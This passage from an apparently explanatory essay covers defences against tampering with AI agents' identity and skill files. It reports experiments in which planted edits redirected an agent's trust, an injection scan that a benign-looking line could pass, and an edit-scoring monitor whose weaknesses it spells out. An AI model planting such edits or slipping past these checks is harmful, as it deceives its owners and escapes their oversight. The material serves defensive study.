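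These results are weaker evidence about an agent's character than the label "identity" suggests. The category also includes the owner's profile, and in the example that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the agent changed whom it trusted but not what it considered risky. They didn't test whether an outsider could turn a polite agent into a belligerent one.

The researchers also tried to protect the files by telling the agent to be cautious about changing them and to wait for the owner's approval. Planted changes then got through 5% of the time instead of 87%. But the success rate for ordinary updates, such as a note of the company's refund policy, also fell, from 100% to at most 13%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably distinguish planted changes from ordinary updates.

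The test was hard for the models because the harmful and harmless requests had the same structure and came through the same chat channel, so the agent could tell them apart only by their content. The agent had also been told to wait for approval, and it mostly did. The experiment shows that approval works but requires the owner's attention. It didn't test how well a model could distinguish the requests if it were told that one came from its owner and the other from a web page.

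Software can also inspect the file before the agent reads it. Hermes, another agent platform, scans SOUL.md for signs of prompt injection at the start of each session, according to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*. Such a scan might catch a hidden command, but the line "Don't stand down" would presumably pass, whoever wrote it, because it contains nothing suspicious.

### Measuring a trait from successive edits

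In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) score the change between two versions of a file instead of scanning one version. They worked with skill files, which tell an agent how to do a task, and measured how strongly a file pushes the agent to seek sensitive data such as passwords. They say the method applies to any text an agent uses.

Like Smallville's software, the method compares texts by their embeddings, here $E(B)$ for the earlier version and $E(A)$ for the later one. It scales both to length 1, subtracts the earlier from the later, and scales the difference to length 1 as well:

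$$d = \frac{E(A)}{\lVert E(A)\rVert} - \frac{E(B)}{\lVert E(B)\rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}\cdot w + b$$

The *trait vector* $w$ and the constant $b$ come from a regression on edits that people have labeled from −1 (a much safer file) to +1 (a file that makes the agent seek much more data). A positive score means the edit increased the trait.

Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and made altered versions that clearly raised or lowered the trait, which gave 68 pairs. They predicted each pair's score with a model fitted to the other 67. The method got the direction right for 62 pairs (91.2%), and its ranking of the edits by severity correlated with the labels at 0.82. All six mistakes had scores close to zero. Keyword rules got only 63.2% right, partly because they didn't distinguish a warning about passwords from a request for them.

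GPT-5.4 judged all 68 edits correctly just by reading them. Leshin and colleagues argue that their method is faster and easier to audit, and it always gives the same score for the same edit. But a general-purpose model's perfect score suggests that these edits were easy to judge. The small changes that Tallam worries about would be harder, and nobody has tested the method on a SOUL.md or on traits such as combativeness.

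The scaling also makes drift harder to track, because the score depends on the direction of an edit and not its size. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with $w = (-0.2,\ 0.3)$ and $b = 0$. An edit that moves a file from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.60, 0.80) scores 0.35. An edit about an eighth as large, from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.78, 0.63), scores 0.36. Leshin and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of successive edits to estimate a file's current level, but twenty changes of a word or two could then add up to as much as twenty rewrites.

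They also ran the method on their engineering assistant, a Hermes agent. The method gave its largest score when a skill gained instructions for logging in to other machines and setting up virtual ones. The researchers count this as a success, and a reviewer should see this kind of edit. The edit appears to have been a legitimate improvement, since an agent that learns to manage servers needs passwords, but an attacker trying to get passwords might add much the same text.

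The method can't distinguish learning from tampering, and a more accurate version couldn't either, because its score depends only on the two texts. Sam's sentence about acting quickly would get the same score whoever had supplied it. An edit is tampering when it comes from someone with no right to make it, and the text doesn't show that. Knowing who wrote the edit wouldn't always be enough to tell which it was, since a stranger can teach an agent something true and an owner can ask for something harmful.

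A reviewer could still use a score to decide which of several hundred edits to look at first, but would then need the log to find out where the edit came from. Leshin and colleagues propose linking each evaluation to the previous one with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a missing version would be noticed, but they leave the details for later. Applying the method to MJ Rathbun would require at least two versions of the SOUL.md, and the operator published only one.
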